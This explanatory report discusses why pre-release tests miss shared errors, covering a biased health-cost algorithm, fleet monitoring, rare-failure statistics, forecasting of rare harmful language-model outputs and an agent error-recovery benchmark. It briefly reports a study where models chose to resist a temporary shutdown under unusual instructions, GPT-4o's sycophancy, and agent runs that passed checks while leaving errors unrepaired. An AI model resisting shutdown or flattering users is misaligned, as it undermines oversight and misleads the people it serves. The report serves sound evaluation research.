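OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o did well in tests before its release. A test can miss a shared error because it scores the system by the same wrong measure developers used in training, because it has too few cases to reveal a rare error, or because evaluators reset the environment before the consequences appear. To estimate how much harm an error would do after release, a company would also need figures that have little to do with the software, such as how long its staff take to notice a problem.

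### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these products, using a large academic hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

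The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Sicker patients usually cost more, but Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and less trust in the health system. A Black patient could therefore get the same score as a healthier White patient, even though the software had no information about race. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

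The industry's usual test could not have revealed this, because it compares predicted costs with actual costs. A larger sample would not have helped, as with OpenAI's A/B test. The software treated both groups about equally by that measure. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The Society of Actuaries also compared ten widely used products, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

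To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions in the same way, each to predict something different, and then looked at the 3% of patients each version ranked highest.

| What the version predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
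| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients in the top 3% from 14.1% to 26.7%. A hospital that compared the three versions by the usual test would have bought the one that predicted total cost, because its top 3% accounted for the most spending. A test that shares a system's flaw can therefore lead a buyer to prefer that system.

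Obermeyer and colleagues also report a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a simulation. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. No version of the software achieved the 46.5% figure.

The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and got the same result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Optum still called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to press reports archived in the AI Incident Database. It said hospitals were meant to use the cost prediction along with other information, especially the doctor's expertise. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using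 the algorithm or provide evidence against the study.

Optum had a point about how hospitals used the scores, but doctors corrected little of the error at the hospital in the study. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made the group 18.3% Black, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9% Black. The case is not evidence about the software that Optum or its competitors sell today. It is also a less clear-cut mistake than the delivery robot's clock, because the programmes were partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of target.

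Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that he hoped developers would run basic audits before their products reached patients. Such an audit needs a second measure of success that the developers did not use in training, and hospitals already had one in their diagnoses and laboratory results.

### Monitoring when every copy is wrong

Operators often look for faults after release by comparing each copy with the others. Suppose each robot makes 900 deliveries a month and normally receives about nine complaints. The company inspects any robot with at least 18 complaints, which is three standard deviations above the fleet's average. A robot with a damaged gripper and 27 complaints stands out.

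Suppose a shared error causes about 27 complaints against every robot. The fleet's average is then 27, and the cut-off rises to 43. A handful of the 4,000 robots exceed it by chance, and the company inspects them and finds nothing unusual. If the couriers were human, some would probably ring the bell at a locked gate, and the complaints would be concentrated on those who didn't. A manager could then see that leaving parcels on the pavement was avoidable.

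If the error arrived in an update, the company can see that complaints have tripled since last month. If the robots have had the error since their first day, 27 complaints a month will look normal. Comparing the fleet with a competitor's robots may help, but not if both companies made the same choice. A hospital that compared its software with a rival product in 2015 would probably have learned little, because predicting cost was the usual approach in the industry.

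Outsiders may have to find such an error, as the Austin school district did by checking its bus cameras. They usually take longer than an automatic alarm would, so a shared error can go undetected for a long time even when it happens every day.

### How much 1,000 successful trials can rule out

Suppose the company tests its robot at 1,000 addresses, judges success correctly and sees no failures. The formula for the standard error then gives zero, as if the company knew for certain that the robot never fails. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could be without making 1,000 successes in a row surprising. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is

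(1 − p)ⁿ

For a failure rate of 0.3%, this is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out rates above 0.3% but not below. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives a simple approximation for other test sizes:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3/n

A failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million deliveries. The fleet of 4,000 robots, each making 30 deliveries a day, makes a million deliveries in just over eight days.

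The true rate may be much lower than 0.3%, or even zero, but the company can't tell from this test. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, it would need three million trials without a failure. The whole fleet makes that many deliveries in 25 days, so the first month of deployment is a far larger test than any the company could run beforehand, but its failures affect real customers.

The 3/n limit also holds only if the trials are independent and similar to the work the robots will do. If the addresses come in streets of ten that succeed or fail together, the limit rises to 3%. If none of the addresses has a locked gate, the test provides no direct evidence about locked gates, however large it is.

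A rare trigger is easy to test once engineers have thought of it. The company could send a robot to 20 locked gates. Even if the robot made the error at only three gates in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 99.9%. The size of a test matters most for triggers that nobody thought to include, because those turn up only by chance.

### Forecasting failures that did not happen in the test

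A language model can give a harmful answer so rarely that evaluators never see it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to estimate this risk from small tests. Because copies of a model are identical, their method lets evaluators learn how thousands of copies would respond to a question by asking one copy repeatedly.

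An ordinary test puts each query to the model once and records whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model will answer it harmfully. A query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 would almost always pass the ordinary test. But if the probabilities in a sample range from one in a billion to one in 1,000, evaluators can use the highest ones to estimate the highest probability in a larger sample.

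They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect these points to lie roughly on a straight line, so they extend the line to estimate the scores of rarer queries. A straight line means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks toward zero by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of queries.

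For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and the worst query has a probability of 0.1%. Between these two levels, the negative base-10 logarithm of the probability falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The table continues the pattern.

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
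|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A test that asked each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have found no harmful answers. The forecast is that the worst of a million queries would produce a harmful answer about once in every 19 attempts.

Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were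 that accurate.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. But the first method's average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would still matter to a developer expecting billions of queries.

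Jones and colleagues also tested whether unusual instructions could make a model choose a harmful action, such as resisting a change that would temporarily shut it down. This is closer to a specification error in a deployed model, since every business that uses the model gives it different instructions. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions and had the model answer multiple-choice questions under them. The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the harmful action was off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where none of the instructions in the small test had made the harmful choice more likely than not.

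Small risks can add up over many queries. If a model receives 100,000 queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data.

Jones and colleagues' method can't find an error that nobody has defined, because evaluators must be able to recognise a harmful behaviour to measure its probability. OpenAI could have used it to forecast extreme sycophancy only after deciding to measure sycophancy. Jones and colleagues also used models from 2024 and assumed that queries after release would be of the same kind as those in the test. If users start using a model in a new way, a forecast based on old queries may be badly wrong. The paper suggests repeating the forecasts during deployment with new queries, which would help with this problem and could warn an operator before the first serious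 failure.

### Errors that outlast the task

Most benchmarks start each task from a clean state, so they don't test whether an agent could have repaired the damage it did in the previous task. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) designed a benchmark that starts just after an agent has made a mistake. They collected 4,568 attempts by 10 models at simulated tasks, such as helping a telephone company's customers or managing someone's payments. From these they selected 129 errors, restored the exact state after each one, and had 12 models continue from there.

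Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues checked whether each error could be undone. They repaired 57 themselves and showed from the environment's code that no available action would repair another 15. They couldn't settle the other 57, although models later corrected four of them. Between 12% and 53% of the errors were thus beyond repair with the tools available. This range applies only to the errors they selected, and they did not measure how often agents make mistakes.

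Each model was tested with four levels of help. A full recovery required the model to correct the error, avoid new damage and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated customer, it also had to follow the company's policy and tell the customer about the error.

| Help given to the model | Errors corrected by GPT-6.1-sol | Full recoveries by GPT-6.1-sol | Errors corrected, all models | Full recoveries, all models |
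|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Guidance on how to repair it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models, but it did not attempt one of the three groups of tasks, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the averages. The table also includes errors that nobody could repair. Of the errors with a known repair, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 54% with guidance.

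Telling most models that they had made an error, or even where it was, hardly helped. An operator that discovers a shared error therefore can't rely on asking every agent to check its recent work. It would do better to find out how to repair the damage and send that guidance to all of them. But even with guidance, most repair attempts failed, so people would have to deal with much of the damage.

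Ordinary scores did not show some of these failures. In one group of tasks, 84 runs passed the original benchmark's check, but 40 of them left the earlier error in place, sometimes a duplicate payment. An evaluator who looked only at the final score would have recorded these 40 runs as successes and then reset the accounts.

Dokme and colleagues also examined 30 attempts step by step to see when repair became impossible. In the nine where they could identify the exact moment, it was the mistaken action itself, so checking the agent's work afterwards, however quickly, would not have helped. Fourteen other errors could still be repaired when the attempt ended. An operator that knew which actions could be repaired and which could not could rely on later checks for the repairable ones and require approval before the others.

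### What reliability tests add to accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measure more than whether an agent completes its task. They divide reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

| Dimension | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
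| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success |
| Safety | How often it breaks the rules of its task, and how severe the violations are |

The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, which tests general assistants. Over two years of new releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The overall reliability score leaves out safety, where the newest models did break fewer rules. Models usually coped well when a tool failed, but many did noticeably worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, so the results don't cover the strongest systems released since then.

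A robustness test can help find a specification error by putting the system in new situations. If the delivery company varied the buildings as well as the wording of its instructions, one of its tests might include a locked gate. But Rabanser and colleagues deliberately don't measure whether an agent's goals match its users' values. They also score one agent at a time, so they don't measure whether many copies would fail on the same day.

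They propose stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful to a programmer who checks its work, but they consider it unacceptable if nobody does. Whether a score is high enough therefore depends on the deployment.

### Combining the factors

The expected cost of a specification error depends on how likely the system is to have one, how many harmful events it causes and how much each event costs. Staff may also be unable to deal with all the events in time, which adds a further cost:

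expected cost = chance of a flaw × copies × trigger rate × time until stopped × loss per event + overload

Like the earlier formula for harmful events, this one assumes that a copy errs every time it meets the trigger. Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer if the factors are related. Suppose every error causes one event a day. Half of the errors last two days and cost $1 per event, and the other half last 58 days and cost $99 per event. Multiplying the average duration of 30 days by the average loss of $50 gives $1,500 per error, but the correct average is (2 × $1 + 58 × $99)/2, or $2,872. An operator that finds its cheap errors quickly and its expensive ones slowly will underestimate its risk if it multiplies the averages.

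Two invented systems each have 100,000 copies. Every copy performs 100 tasks a day and meets the trigger once in ten days, so each system makes 10,000 errors a day and would score 99.9% on a representative benchmark. Each operator takes 30 days to stop the error, by which time it has happened 300,000 times.

In the first system, staff correct each error immediately for $1, or $300,000 in total. In the second, each error causes a permanent loss of $50, or $15 million in total. If each system had a 10% chance of containing the flaw, the expected costs before release were $30,000 and $1.5 million.

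Overload can make the first system much more like the second. Suppose its staff can correct only 8,000 errors a day, and each of the other 2,000 becomes a permanent $50 loss. Over 30 days, correcting 240,000 errors costs $240,000, and the remaining 60,000 cost $3 million. The total is more than ten times the original estimate, although the software and its error rate are unchanged.

An operator can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Halving the second system's error rate would save $7.5 million. Stopping the error after three days instead of 30 would save $13.5 million. For the first system, with enough staff, faster detection would save only $270,000, which might not cover the cost of the extra monitoring.

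### What benchmarks are for

A defender of benchmarks could reply that nobody designed them to estimate any of this. Developers need to compare models quickly, sometimes several times a week, and they can't deploy 100,000 copies of each one to see what happens. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that average success provides "a clean optimization target", even though they think it hides too much.

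This is a good reply when the two models being compared would do the same job and make the same kinds of error. The number of copies, the time until someone stops an error and the loss per event are then roughly equal for both, so a model with half the error rate should cause about half the loss. A company choosing between two models to sort its email can probably rely on a benchmark.

The reply is weaker when the models fail in different ways. If one model makes twice as many errors as the other but all of them are easy to correct, it could do much less harm despite its lower score. The reply also fails when the benchmark uses the wrong measure, as the comparison of the three health predictors shows. And a company that has used a benchmark to choose the better of two models still doesn't know whether that model is safe enough to release.

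Some of the missing figures are available before release if someone collects them. The operator knows how many copies it plans to run. It can test how quickly its staff can restore an earlier version, and it can use a simulation like SecondChance to find out which actions an agent can undo. Other figures depend on events that haven't happened yet:

| Factor | What people can learn before release | What they can't learn from a test |
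|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | Whether the system makes errors they know how to recognise | Whether it has an error that their measure of success also misses |
| Trigger rate | How often known triggers occur now | How often they will occur after users or surroundings change |
| Time until stopped | How long a repair or rollback takes once someone orders it | How long an unfamiliar error will go unnoticed |
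| Loss per event | What a typical error costs and whether the software allows a repair | What will be at stake when a real error happens |
| Overload | How many failures the staff can handle | How many copies will meet an unfamiliar trigger at once |

A company can roughly estimate its detection delay by putting a harmless fault into a few robots without telling the staff who monitor them. If the staff take a week to notice parcels with the wrong colour of label, they are unlikely to notice a subtler error sooner. But the planners can only choose a fault they can imagine, and the staff may take much longer to recognise one nobody has thought of.
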